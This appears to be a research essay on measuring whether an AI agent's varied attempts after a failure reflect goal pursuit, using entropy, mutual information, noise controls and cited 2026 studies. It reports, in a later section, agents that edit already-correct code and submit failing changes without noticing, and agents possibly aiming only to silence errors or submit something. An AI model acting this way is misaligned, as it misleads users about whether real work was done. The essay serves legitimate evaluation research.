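Suppose an agent has two possible actions, each a single token, with scores 2 and 0. It chooses the second action 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 27% of the time at temperature 2. The entropy of its choices rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, and the effective number of actions from 1.44 to 1.79, although the goal, the obstacle and the scores stay the same. Near temperature 0 the agent almost always takes the first action, and at very high temperatures it splits almost evenly between the two.

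The effect of temperature depends on the gaps between the scores. Another model with scores of 4 and 0 would behave at temperature 2 exactly as this one does at temperature 1. Setting two models to the same temperature therefore doesn't make them equally random.

Real actions contain many tokens, most of which don't affect the strategy. In a shell command, the program's name often determines the strategy, while later tokens set options and file names. Suppose the converter's name scores 6 and the browser's scores 0, while ten possible output file names have nearly equal scores. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the browser's share from 0.2% to only 4.7%, but the file names vary widely at either setting. Agent X's six different command lines could have arisen this way. Many agents also write out their reasoning before acting, so they may choose a strategy long before the command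 begins. An analyst should therefore measure the effect of temperature on strategies, not on the text of commands.

### Fewer loops at higher temperatures

Diffusion language models fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on two such models, LLaDA and iLLaDA, each with 8 billion parameters, on simulated household chores, science experiments, a grid world and text adventures. The agents often repeated an action that had just failed. The researchers think this happens because the model first fills in the positions it is most confident about, and it can confidently reuse the failed action because that action is already in the transcript.

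This measure counts as a retry each complete occurrence of an action, or of an alternating pair of actions, after the first. AAAAAA contains five retries and ABABABAB contains three. The retry percentage is the number of retries divided by the limit of 30 steps.

Two models each ran at two temperatures, only 0.1 apart, with three ways of selecting actions on four sets of tasks, which gives 24 comparisons between the temperatures. The lower temperature produced a higher average retry percentage in 21 of them. This pattern is consistent, but the comparisons reuse the same models and tasks, so they are not 24 independent pieces of evidence.

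The counting rule also limits what we can conclude from the result. An agent that repeats one action for all 30 steps scores 97%. An agent that alternates between two actions scores only 47%, although it tries nothing new after its second step. Cycling through three actions fits neither pattern. A higher temperature could therefore lower the percentage by interrupting loops with stray actions, without leading to any new strategy. Like retry persistence, the count covers only immediate repetition. The rule as described also doesn't require the repeated action to have failed, so several steps in one direction across a grid might count as retries.

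Fewer retries did not always bring more success, either. In one method, the agent generated 20 candidate actions and favoured those to which the model assigned the highest probability given the task. On the household tasks at temperature 0.9, iLLaDA retried less with this method than when it executed the first valid action, but it also succeeded less often and made less progress. The researchers' own method scores each candidate by how well the situation and the action together predict the text of the task. It had the lowest retry percentage in all 16 settings and a higher success rate than executing the first valid action in 13 of them.

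With this task-based scoring, raising iLLaDA's temperature from 0.9 to 1.0 in the grid world increased success from 15.8% to 20.2%. With scoring by probability, success went from 8.9% to 8.0% after the same change. Random proposals may help mainly when the selection among them takes the task into account, but each figure comes from only three random seeds.

### Solved problems and distinct plans

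Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, varied temperature over a much wider range. They used 1,833 programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved at most twice in 64 independent tries. They drew four solutions for each problem and counted it as solved if at least one was correct. The model solved 42 problems at the standard temperature of 0.85 and 64 at 1.5, but only 34 at 2.5, because the quality of its output had collapsed.

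These were independent first attempts, not attempts after a failure, and the count doesn't show how many strategies the model used. The gain may also be exaggerated, because choosing problems that ordinary sampling had rarely solved favours any setting that changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers also tried to produce distinct strategies directly. In their method, GROOT, the model draws up a tree of ways to approach the problem and selects different paths through it. Each path becomes a plan, and in response to a separate request, the model writes a solution that follows it. With four solutions per problem, GROOT solved 155 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42 at the standard temperature and 60 at a temperature of 1.5.

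Gurung and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5 would need about 26 solutions per problem to match this. They scale down from the 379 problems solved with 64 solutions each, which assumes that the total rises in proportion to the number of solutions. That assumption predicts 24 solved problems with four solutions, but the actual number was 60, so the number needed is probably lower than 26. A power curve through the two known points gives about 17, still four times as many as GROOT used.

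GROOT plans and solves in separate requests, so each can have its own temperature. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the average number of solved problems from 146 to 169. Raising the solving temperature helped up to 1.0, but the average fell to 141 at 2.0. In this setting, high randomness helped with choosing an approach but hurt carrying it out, and using a single temperature for the whole run can't separate these effects.

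GROOT solved far more problems than ordinary sampling even at a planning temperature of 0.1, so most of its advantage didn't depend on randomness in the plans. Some of the advantage may come from planning before coding rather than from having different plans, but the counts alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### More words but less variety of meaning

The gap between varied text and varied content was widest in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three copies of a model talk to one another for 200 rounds without a topic or task. They repeated this with four models at five temperatures from 0 to 2.

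As temperature rose from 0 to 2, the number of different words that the model Phi-4 used grew about 36-fold, but the average embedding distance between its separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. Semantic diversity did not consistently rise or fall with temperature. Conversations generally moved furthest from their starting subject at intermediate temperatures, while the effect of temperature on differences between conversations was different for each model.

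At temperature 2, the transcripts contained many strings of unrelated words. An embedding model may place all such passages close together because they have no clear meaning to distinguish them, so the low distance doesn't imply that the texts were alike. The result concerns open conversation, which has no failures and no goal, but an analyst who counts an agent's distinct command lines could mistake random variety for useful variety, as could one who counts distinct words here.

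None of these three studies sorted attempts after a failure into strategies and counted them at different temperatures, so it is still unclear how much temperature changes the number of strategies an agent tries when its first approach fails.

### Models that don't accept a temperature

Some current commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include one, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a common interface to many models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't support temperature either, and it reports the same for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, users of Claude Opus 4.1 could still set either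 the temperature or a related limit called top_p in August 2025, but not both.

For these Claude models, OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting and still processes the request. An analyst who varied the temperature would run the same configuration each time and could wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the agent. One way to check is to ask the model for a random word many times at the lowest and highest settings and see whether the spread of answers changes.

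Reasoning effort changes how much the model works out before it acts, so it isn't a substitute for temperature. Researchers can still vary the temperature of models they run themselves, as Qiu and colleagues and Gurung and colleagues did. For other models, they have to rely on controls that don't change the randomness.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the diversity an agent shows across repeated runs of the same task. To measure it for the report.pdf task, the analyst installs the missing PDF engine, starts several runs from the point just before the first conversion and records the strategy in each. The analyst can then compare these unblocked runs with the continuations from just after the error.

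If agent Y uses the converter in all six unblocked runs, its noise floor is 0 bits, and the 1.92 bits it shows after the failure are a clear change. But if Y already split its unblocked runs among the converter, the browser, the library and the word processor in the same 1, 2, 2, 1 proportions, the floor is also 1.92 bits. In that case, its varied attempts after the failure are no evidence that it reacted to the error.

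Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee a floor of 0. Kong and colleagues found that separate conversations still differed at that setting because each began with different speaker names. Dates and process numbers can have a similar effect in a terminal. Yagubyan's repeated runs of office tasks varied even without a deliberate obstacle. An analyst should therefore measure the floor for each agent and task.

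Diversity can also rise above the floor because the agent drops the strategy that failed. Suppose an agent uses the converter in 90% of unblocked runs and the browser, the library and the word processor in 3.3% each. If it gives up the converter after the error and keeps its other preferences in the same proportions, its entropy rises from 0.63 to 1.58 bits, even though it has only removed one option. To test whether the failure changed the agent's other preferences, the analyst can remove the failed strategy from the unblocked runs, recalculate the remaining shares and compare them with the shares after the failure. This takes many runs, because 30 unblocked runs would contain only about one use of each rare strategy.

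The text of the failed call may also influence the next attempt. Running additional continuations with a neutral message in place of the error, as in Gumaan's experiment, would help separate this effect from the effect of the failure.

### A temperature sweep as a control

If the model's temperature can be changed, the analyst can repeat both the unblocked and the blocked runs at several temperatures to see how much variety randomness alone can produce. If the failure adds 1.5 bits at every setting and raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 adds only 0.2 bits, extra randomness is a poor explanation for the variety after the failure. If the two effects are about the same size, differences between agents could easily come from their temperature settings.

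An analyst comparing two models should choose temperatures at which their noise floors match, even if those temperatures differ. The temperature sweep should stop before the output breaks down, because commands that no longer run can look like new strategies and can lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to the choice of route.

### A random agent with the same entropy

Another control compares the agent with a simulated one that is equally varied but takes no account of the situation. Suppose a script that needs both the internet and a local archive fails to fetch a file. The error message shows which of two conditions applies:

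- **Network down:** a local backup or a cached copy would work.
- **Archive damaged:** a direct download or a mirror site would work.

Agent F chooses evenly between the two strategies that fit. Agent R chooses evenly among all four, whatever the error message. If the conditions are equally frequent, each agent uses each strategy a quarter of the time overall, so both have an entropy of 2 bits. But F's first attempt always succeeds, while R's succeeds half the time.

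R is the random agent matched to F. To build such an agent for any real agent, the analyst pools the real agent's attempts from all conditions, calculates how often each strategy occurs, and draws strategies at random in those proportions. The analyst has to pool the conditions because a random agent matched within a single condition would have the same distribution of strategies as the real agent, so comparing the two distributions would reveal no difference.

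Random variety can still improve a search, even though it is not a response to the obstacle. If R made four independent attempts, at least one would succeed 94% of the time, whereas an agent that kept repeating one unsuitable strategy would never succeed.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much an agent's choice of strategy depends on the condition. If $S$ is the strategy and $C$ is the goal or the obstacle,

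$$I(S;C) = H(S) - H(S \mid C)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of the strategies over all conditions together, and $H(S \mid C)$ is their average entropy within a condition. F has 2 bits of entropy overall but only 1 bit within each condition, because it splits evenly between two strategies in each, so its mutual information is 1 bit. R has 2 bits both overall and within each condition, so its mutual information is 0.

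The same quantity can be written as

$$I(S;C) = \sum_{s,c} p(s,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid s)}{p(c)}$$

This form shows what an observer could infer from the agent's action. Before seeing the action, the observer gives each condition a probability of 1/2. If F uses the backup, the network must be down, so the probability of that condition doubles to 1 and the observer gains 1 bit of information. If R uses the backup, the observer learns nothing about the condition. The scoring method of Qiu and colleagues applies the same idea by favouring actions that make the task easier to predict.

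Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the conditions. With two equally frequent conditions, the maximum is 1 bit, however many strategies the agent uses, so values from experiments with different numbers of conditions aren't directly comparable. Mutual information also doesn't measure variety. An agent that always uses the backup when the network is down and always uses the mirror when the archive is damaged also reaches that maximum, although it never varies its response to either problem.

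For this reason, the analyst should report both mutual information and the variety within each condition. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports both for the reasoning that agents produce during reinforcement learning, using the input as the condition instead of the obstacle. The table applies that paper's four categories to the file task.

| Variety within a condition | Dependence on the condition | Name in *RAGEN-2* | Example |
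|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Diverse reasoning | Agent F |
| High | Low | Template collapse | Agent R |
| Low | High | Compressed reasoning | Always the backup, or always the mirror, depending on the problem |
| Low | Low | Low-entropy collapse | Always a direct download |

Entropy can stay high in template collapse even though the reasoning hardly depends on the input. *RAGEN-2* reports that mutual information correlated significantly more strongly with task performance than entropy did. This finding is about reasoning, not routes after a failure, and a correlation doesn't show that greater dependence on the input caused better performance. *RAGEN-2* treats high values on both measures as the ideal, but low variety may be just as good for an agent recovering from a failure, provided that its single response to each problem works.

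### Swapping the goal after a failure

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the goal affects which action a model prefers after a failure. They took 208 situations from the household tasks in which the agent had repeated an action, and paired each repeated action with a different one that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, had selected. They kept the history and the two actions fixed, replaced the task description with each of ten others chosen at random, and checked whether the model's preference between the actions reversed.

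LLaDA's preference reversed in 6.6% of the 2,080 comparisons, and Qwen's in 44.4%. LLaDA preferred to repeat the failed action almost regardless of the task, which is evidence that its retries had little to do with the goal.

The figure for Qwen is less informative. Qwen had selected the alternative actions for the original task, so it probably started out preferring actions that suited that task in particular, which would make reversals more likely. A reversal also doesn't show that the newly preferred action would help with the new task. The test compares the probabilities of only two given actions and leaves out any other strategy the agent might have tried.

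Swapping the goal changes only the task description in the transcript, which is an advantage over changing the obstacle. But the earlier actions no longer make sense, because the agent took them in pursuit of another goal.

### Bias in small samples

Estimates of mutual information from a few attempts are usually too high. In an extreme case, agent R makes one attempt in each condition. The two strategies differ three times out of four, and the estimate is then 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.75 bits, although the true value is 0.

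The bias arises because small samples tend to give entropy estimates that are too low. With six attempts, R's estimated entropy would average 1.56 bits instead of 2. The entropy within each condition is estimated from fewer attempts than the overall entropy, so it is underestimated by more, and subtracting it from the overall entropy makes the mutual information estimate too high. R's estimated mutual information averages 0.24 bits with six attempts per condition and about 0.04 with 30.

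An analyst can check for this by shuffling the condition labels among the attempts and recalculating. Each shuffle represents a random agent with exactly the same strategies as the real one. Suppose F makes six attempts in each condition, three with each of that condition's two strategies, which gives an estimate of 1 bit. The 924 ways to divide its twelve attempts into two groups of six have an average mutual information of 0.25 bits. Only six of them reach 1 bit, so chance alone would produce F's result about 0.6% of the time.

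Like Good's and Chao's formulas, the test requires independent attempts. Mistakenly counting one strategy as several also inflates the estimate. If every command line counts as its own strategy, almost every attempt is unique and the estimate approaches its maximum for any agent.

### Dependence that doesn't help

High mutual information doesn't show that the agent's response is useful. Agent W, for example, tries the two network strategies when the network is down and the two local ones when the archive is damaged. Its choices depend on the condition as strongly as F's do, but they always fail. The formula can't distinguish between F and W because it doesn't take into account which strategies work.

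The analyst therefore also needs to measure fit. A simple way is to compare the share of attempts that suit the condition in which the agent made them with the share that would have suited the other condition.

| Agent | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Suit their own condition | Would suit the other condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| R | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
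| W | 2 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Only F shows goal-sensitive variety, which is variety that changes in a fitting way when the goal or the obstacle changes.

Repeating the failed call can also produce dependence. Suppose the failed call was a direct download in one condition and a read from the backup in the other. An agent that always repeats the failed call would score 1 bit of mutual information without adapting. The file task prevents this because the same script fails in both conditions. The agent may still be reacting to particular words in the error message, so the analyst should vary the wording within each condition.

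Conversely, the mutual information can be 0 even if the agent takes the goal into account. If the file were also on a memory stick that works in both conditions, a sensible agent might use the stick every time. The conditions reveal goal-sensitivity only if they call for different strategies.

### When reward stops

When an action stops bringing an animal food, which researchers call extinction, the animal's behaviour often becomes more variable. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rewarded six rats for pressing the middle one of five levers and then stopped all rewards. The entropy of the rats' lever choices rose from a range of 0.1 to 1.3 bits during training to a range of 1.1 to 2.0 bits after the rewards stopped. The maximum, reached by pressing all five levers equally often, is 2.3 bits.

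At the same time, the researchers moved the rats to a chamber that looked and smelled different, so the new surroundings may account for some of the increase. When the rats returned to the first chamber, their presses became less variable again, even though there was still no reward. Benavides and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Antonitis in which rats poked their noses into a slot 50 centimetres long. The places they poked became less variable while they received food for poking, and more variable when the food stopped.

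Behaviour can become more variable without including a new approach. In *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning*, Rossi and Yin (2015) let thirsty mice lick sugar water from a spout. When the spout was empty the next day, the mice licked more slowly and the length of their licks varied more, but changing the length of a lick couldn't get them any sugar water. In the report.pdf task, the nearest equivalent is agent X's attempt to get past the missing engine by changing the page size.

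Researchers also dispute whether reward can strengthen variability itself. Page and Neuringer fed pigeons only if a sequence of eight pecks on two keys differed from a set number of the bird's previous sequences. The pigeons produced highly varied sequences, but were much more repetitive when fed on a similar schedule regardless of which keys they pecked. Page and Neuringer concluded that animals can learn to be variable, just as they can learn to press harder or faster.

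Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, favour another explanation. Under the pigeons' rule, a sequence that has just earned food can't earn it again for a while, so the pigeon becomes less likely to repeat it. Sequences it hasn't used recently can earn food and become more likely. This keeps the behaviour varied even if reward acts only on particular sequences. The comparison condition doesn't rule this out, because pigeons in it could keep earning food with a single sequence.

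The other evidence can be interpreted either way. Alcohol disrupts repetitive behaviour but has little effect on behaviour that is already variable. Neuringer takes this as support for an internal random process that doesn't rely on memory. Nergaard and Holth count it among several signs that variability differs from other behaviour that reward strengthens. Another sign is that rewarded behaviour normally becomes more accurate as the reward approaches, whereas variability declines.

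An agent's varied attempts are ambiguous in the same way. An agent that simply avoided whatever had just failed would produce varied attempts, even if it had no general tendency to vary its behaviour. The analyst could test for this by adapting the pigeons' comparison condition so that the agent receives error messages recorded from another run, whatever it does. If its attempts remain just as varied, the variety depends on receiving errors, not on which strategies failed.

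Nergaard and Holth also point out that the entropy measure in these experiments describes how evenly an animal uses the available sequences, not how unpredictable its next sequence is. An agent that cycles through four failed strategies in a fixed order has the maximum entropy of 2 bits, but anyone who has seen one full cycle can predict its next attempt. The analyst can detect this cycle by also calculating the entropy of each strategy given the one before it, which is 0 for the fixed cycle and 2 bits for an agent that chooses among the four at random.

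## What a diversity score is evidence of

Once an analyst has ruled out random variety, a high diversity score may be evidence that the agent will succeed more often, and that it varies its attempts because it is pursuing a goal. The evidence on success comes mostly from first ideas and complete runs, not from attempts after a failure. The conclusion about goals depends on an argument with several steps, and diversity supports only some of them.

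### First ideas and medals

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 trajectories of agents building machine-learning models for MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from past Kaggle prediction competitions. The agents used six language models and scaffolds that first draft up to five ideas, then debug and improve the resulting programs. The researchers recorded the kind of model the agent planned to train in each draft, such as decision trees or a neural network for images, and calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices. They measured performance by the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned a medal in the original competition.

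Entropy and medal rate had a correlation of 0.57, so entropy statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in medal rate. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a later paper on how agents form research ideas, cites the study as showing that diversity predicts performance. This describes the correlation fairly, but the agents fell into two clusters, with those built on o3 and the two gpt-oss models having more varied ideas and winning more medals than those built on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. A more capable model may both know more techniques and carry them out better, so two such clusters can produce a high correlation even if diversity makes no difference within either.

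The entropy score also mixes variety within a task with variety across tasks. Five ideas can have an entropy of at most 2.32 bits, but the scores in the study ran from about 2.5 to 4.5 bits, so they must pool ideas from many tasks. An agent that always proposed decision trees for tables and the same neural network for images would get a positive score even though its ideas never varied within a task. Counting the different kinds of machine-learning model proposed for each task is simpler and avoids this problem. In the first five ideas for a task, the stronger models used 3.5 kinds on average and the weaker ones 2.8. This count also correlated with the medal rate.

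To test whether diversity affects performance, the researchers changed the prompt for one language model, DeepSeek R1, and ran it on 22 of the tasks, ten times each, under two scaffolds. The standard prompt showed the agent its earlier ideas and asked for different ideas and increasingly complex solutions. The low-diversity prompt dropped both requests and asked for ideas similar to the earlier ones. With this prompt, the share of tasks whose drafts used at most two kinds of machine-learning model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% under one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% under the other.

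Two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form, accounted for roughly half of that fall. On these tasks, the low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. The standard agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas that worked. Only this part of the study bears on behaviour after a failure, and it shows how variety can help an agent that can't carry out its favourite idea. However, the low-diversity agents had instructions in their prompt to keep their ideas similar, so their persistence with T5 isn't evidence of how agents behave without those instructions.

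An appendix makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers removed every feature of the scaffold that encouraged diversity, but didn't ask for similar ideas, and varied the sampling temperature from 0.05 to 2. The medal rate stayed between 44% and 46%, about the same as the 45.5% for the standard agent under that scaffold. So the loss in the main experiment seems to come from asking for similar ideas, and the usual encouragement of diversity may add little. Of the five performance measures, only a rating based on head-to-head comparisons improved significantly with temperature, rising by 47 points, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons. The appendix gives no diversity scores at these temperatures, so the flat medal rate could mean either that diversity didn't matter or that temperature barely changed diversity.

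### Training an agent to vary its routes

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, rewarded diversity directly during training. Their method, TJPO, starts from an existing form of reinforcement learning that runs the agent eight times on each task and reinforces the runs that did better than the group's average. Giving all eight runs the same bonus for being a diverse group would have no effect, since the bonus would raise the average by the same amount. TJPO therefore gives each run its own credit, equal to its average distance from the other runs:

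$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(z_i, z_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of runs, and $z_i$ describes run $i$ by features the researchers chose. In simulated household tasks, one description was the share of the agent's moves that went to each location. A run that goes to the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet has a share of one third for each. A run that goes only to the toilet and the cabinet has a share of one half for each. The distance between these two runs is 0.71. Like the Jaccard distance, this description ignores the order of the visits.

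The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The presence and repetition penalties are settings that make a model less likely to reuse words already in its text. Both diversity scores are mean pairwise distances among successful runs.

| Method | Success (%) | Diversity of locations | Diversity of action types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.6 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| Ordinary training, presence penalty | 90.8 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
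| Ordinary training, repetition penalty | 92.3 | 0.087 | 0.049 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied locations | 90.5 | 0.132 | 0.060 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied action types | 86.8 | 0.100 | 0.078 |

Penalties on words barely changed the agent's routes. Rewarding varied locations raised route diversity by about half and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point, while rewarding varied action types lowered it by almost five points. Since each row comes from a single training run, the smaller differences in success could be due to chance.

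Fu and colleagues then tested whether the variety was useful. They used a stronger diversity reward and 15 tasks that the agent could complete by fetching an object from either of two kinds of location. In one test, they instructed the agent to avoid one kind of location. Success without breaking this rule rose from 77.1% with ordinary training to 85.4% with TJPO. In the other test, one kind of location was unavailable, and the agent found out only when it tried to go there or use something there. Success rose from 77.9% with ordinary training to 85.4% with TJPO.

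The second test comes closest to measuring recovery from a failure, but its success rate includes runs that never met the obstacle. Blocking each of the two sources in turn limits this problem. If every run goes first to one of them, half the runs will meet the obstacle on average, whichever source the agent prefers, so an agent can't improve its score just by varying its first choice. If runs that avoid the obstacle also succeed as often as runs on the original tasks, success among the runs that met it rose from about 57% to 73%. The true figures could be different, because an agent may search other places first and the test used only 15 tasks and one training run per method.

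### Consistent agents, right and wrong

Other studies link success to consistency, which looks like the opposite result. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. A model was right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where it used at most two different action sequences, but only 41% to 65% of the time where it used four or more. Mehta compared complete runs from the start of each task and didn't separate what happened after a failure.

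Much of the gap reflects difficulty, because hard questions can lead to both varied searches and wrong answers. After adjustment for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and remained substantial for Gemini 3 Pro. The adjustment measured difficulty by how often the same four models answered correctly, so it may be imperfect.

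An agent can also be consistently wrong. In Mehta's question-answering study, this happened on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, but it was far more common in coding. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 programming tasks. GPT-5 submitted a change in every run, but on 19 tasks none of its five changes passed the tests. For Llama 4, this happened on 33 tasks. Failed changes for the same task resembled one another much more than changes for different tasks did, which Mehta interprets as the agent repeating the same misunderstanding. However, changes for the same bug often edit the same files, so they would probably resemble one another somewhat even if the ideas behind them differed.

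An agent can be consistent in one respect and varied in another. Of the four models in the coding study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied the least in the number of steps it took, but the changes it submitted differed the most between runs. It also had the highest success rate, solving the task in 65% of its runs, compared with 44% for GPT-5.

These findings are consistent because the value of variety depends on how many attempts an agent gets and whether it can tell when one has failed. For example, an agent might have three strategies that succeed independently of one another, one on 60% of tasks and the other two on 40% each. The table compares three ways of choosing among them, assuming the agent recognises every failure.

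| Agent's choice of strategy | Success with one attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best strategy | 60% | 60% |
| All three in random order | 47% | 86% |
| The best strategy first, then the others | 60% | 86% |

Consistency is better when an agent gets one attempt, and variety is better when it gets three. An agent that tries its best strategy first and switches only after a failure gets both advantages. It would look entirely consistent across repeated runs of a new task, because its variety appears only after a failure. The research agents in the MLE-bench study could test several ideas and keep the best, so variety gave them more chances. An agent that submits a wrong change without noticing the failure has no reason to try its other strategies.

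### From varied attempts to goal pursuit

The argument that varied attempts are a sign of goal pursuit has four premises:

1. After a failure, the agent tried distinct strategies.
2. Random variation doesn't explain this.
3. Neither a learned list of fallbacks nor the scaffold explains it.
4. The best remaining explanation is that the agent chose its actions for their expected effect on the goal.

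This is an inference to the best explanation, so the correct explanation could be one that nobody has considered. A diversity score is direct evidence only about the premise concerning distinct strategies.

### Whether the strategies are distinct

A critic can object that the analyst creates the variety by deciding how to group the attempts. For example, when an agent fetches a spray bottle from the bathroom instead of the dresser, one analyst may call it a new strategy while another calls it the same search in a different place.

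Evaluators can answer this objection if, before looking at the attempts, they define a distinct strategy by whether it avoids the obstacle, as described earlier. Fetching the bottle from elsewhere then counts as a new strategy if the dresser is out of reach, but not if the agent's gripper is broken. Agent Y's use of the browser and the Python library avoids the missing engine under any reasonable grouping, so the objection weakens claims about the exact number of strategies more than the claim that Y tried more than one.

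### Confusion after an error

A critic may object that an agent's noise floor rises after an error, so an increase in diversity at that point is a sign of confusion. An error message puts the model in a less familiar situation, where it may have no clear preference among its options, so its choices spread out. Mehta's question-answering results make this plausible, since the models took more varied paths on questions they were more likely to get wrong.

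Agent Y's six continuations don't rule out random choice. Y retried the converter once and used other strategies five times. An agent that chose at random among the converter, the browser, the library and the word processor would retry the converter at most once in six continuations about 53% of the time.

Confusion may make an agent's choices more varied, but it wouldn't make them fit the obstacle. Suppose a second version of the task has the PDF engine, but a display fault disables the browser and the word processor, and the first error comes from the browser. A confused agent would still spread its attempts over all four strategies, while an agent that responds to the obstacle would turn to the converter or the library. The noise controls, mutual information and check of fit described earlier can measure that difference.

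### Fallback lists and scaffolds

Fitting responses can also come from memory. The model could have learned from its training data to follow the missing-engine error with "print from a browser" without working out what printing would achieve. A scaffold rule such as "after an error, use a different tool" can have the same effect.

Scaffolds influence diversity. In the study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, two kinds of machine-learning model made up 70% of o3's first ideas under one scaffold. Under another, whose prompt asked for different ideas, the four most common kinds made up 68%. An analyst can test whether a scaffold's instructions explain an agent's changes of strategy by removing retry rules and requests for variety, then running the same model again. If it still changes its strategy after a failure, those instructions didn't cause the change.

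Training can also reward variety for its own sake. TJPO gives credit to unusual runs whether or not they succeed, in addition to rewarding success. An agent trained this way may try varied routes because training reinforced variety, so its diversity is weak evidence of goal pursuit, even though that diversity seems to have made the agent more robust.

A learned list is harder to rule out than a scaffold. Researchers can use obstacles that are unlikely to appear in the training data, as Singh and colleagues did with their altered tasks. A more direct test is to change the goal so that the usual fallback no longer achieves it. Suppose the PDF must have a password, which only the Python library can set in this environment. An agent working through a list would probably still try the browser, while one that considers what each option does would go straight to the library.

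The supposed list might simply have another entry for passwords. An extra entry could explain success on any single test, but this explanation becomes less plausible as an agent handles more new combinations of goals and obstacles. If the list must also contain the right response to combinations the model has never encountered, it is no longer a simpler explanation than the model choosing actions for their effects.

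### Which goal the agent pursues

Even if an agent chooses its actions for their effects, it may not be aiming for the effect in the instruction. An agent that tries four ways to make a PDF may be aiming to produce the file, to stop the error messages, or to end the task with something to submit. Any of these goals could lead it to vary its attempts.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta tested what agents do when a task is already complete by fixing the bug before each run but still giving the agent the original bug report. An agent whose goal was a working program should have noticed that there was nothing to fix, but every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. The agents may have been aiming to submit a change, taken the report as an instruction to edit something, or failed to check whether the bug was still there. In any case, they didn't reliably stop working toward the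 apparent goal once it had been achieved.

An analyst can answer the objection by finding situations where the rival goals call for different actions. For report.pdf, the analyst could place a correct PDF in the folder just after the converter fails and let the agent see it. An agent whose goal is to have the file should check it and stop, while one whose goal is to complete a conversion should continue. Suppressing the error message without creating the file would test whether the agent's goal is only to make the errors go away. If the agent stops when a correct PDF exists and keeps trying when none does, across such changes, the intended goal explains more of its behaviour than the rival goals.

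An agent can fail these tests and still have a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect limited capabilities. For example, an agent may have the goal of producing the PDF but lack the knowledge that a browser can make one.

### Why diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient

An agent can pursue a goal without showing any diversity, because one well-chosen switch of strategy can be enough. Suppose that in all six continuations an agent reads the converter's error message, finds that the engine is missing and prints the report from the browser. Its effective number of strategies is 1, the same as agent X's, although X never gets past the obstacle. The two agents differ only in their novelty relative to the failed attempt and in their success.

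Diversity does not guarantee goal pursuit either. A short script could try the converter, the browser, the library and the word processor in that order, moving on only when one fails to produce report.pdf. This script meets the conditions on distinct strategies and noise, since it can use four strategies and involves no randomness. But it fails the condition on learned or built-in fallbacks, because a programmer chose the strategies and their order, and the script would follow that order even if the instruction changed to require a password.

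Low diversity after a failure is weak evidence against goal pursuit unless the agent also keeps failing in the same way. High diversity is a reason to run the tests with changed goals and obstacles, which provide most of the evidence about goal pursuit.

### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Two formal measures assess how well a stated goal accounts for behaviour, rather than whether the behaviour is varied. One is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

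The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. For an agent pursuing $U$, the method predicts the probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ as

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d',s]}}$$

This is the softmax formula again, with expected utility as the score and $\beta$ in place of $1/T$. The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably the agent chooses good actions. For a single decision with $n$ options, MEG is the advantage of the best such prediction over a uniform guess:

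$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\ E\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

The average is over what the agent actually does. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. If it always does so, its MEG is 0.69, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for two options.

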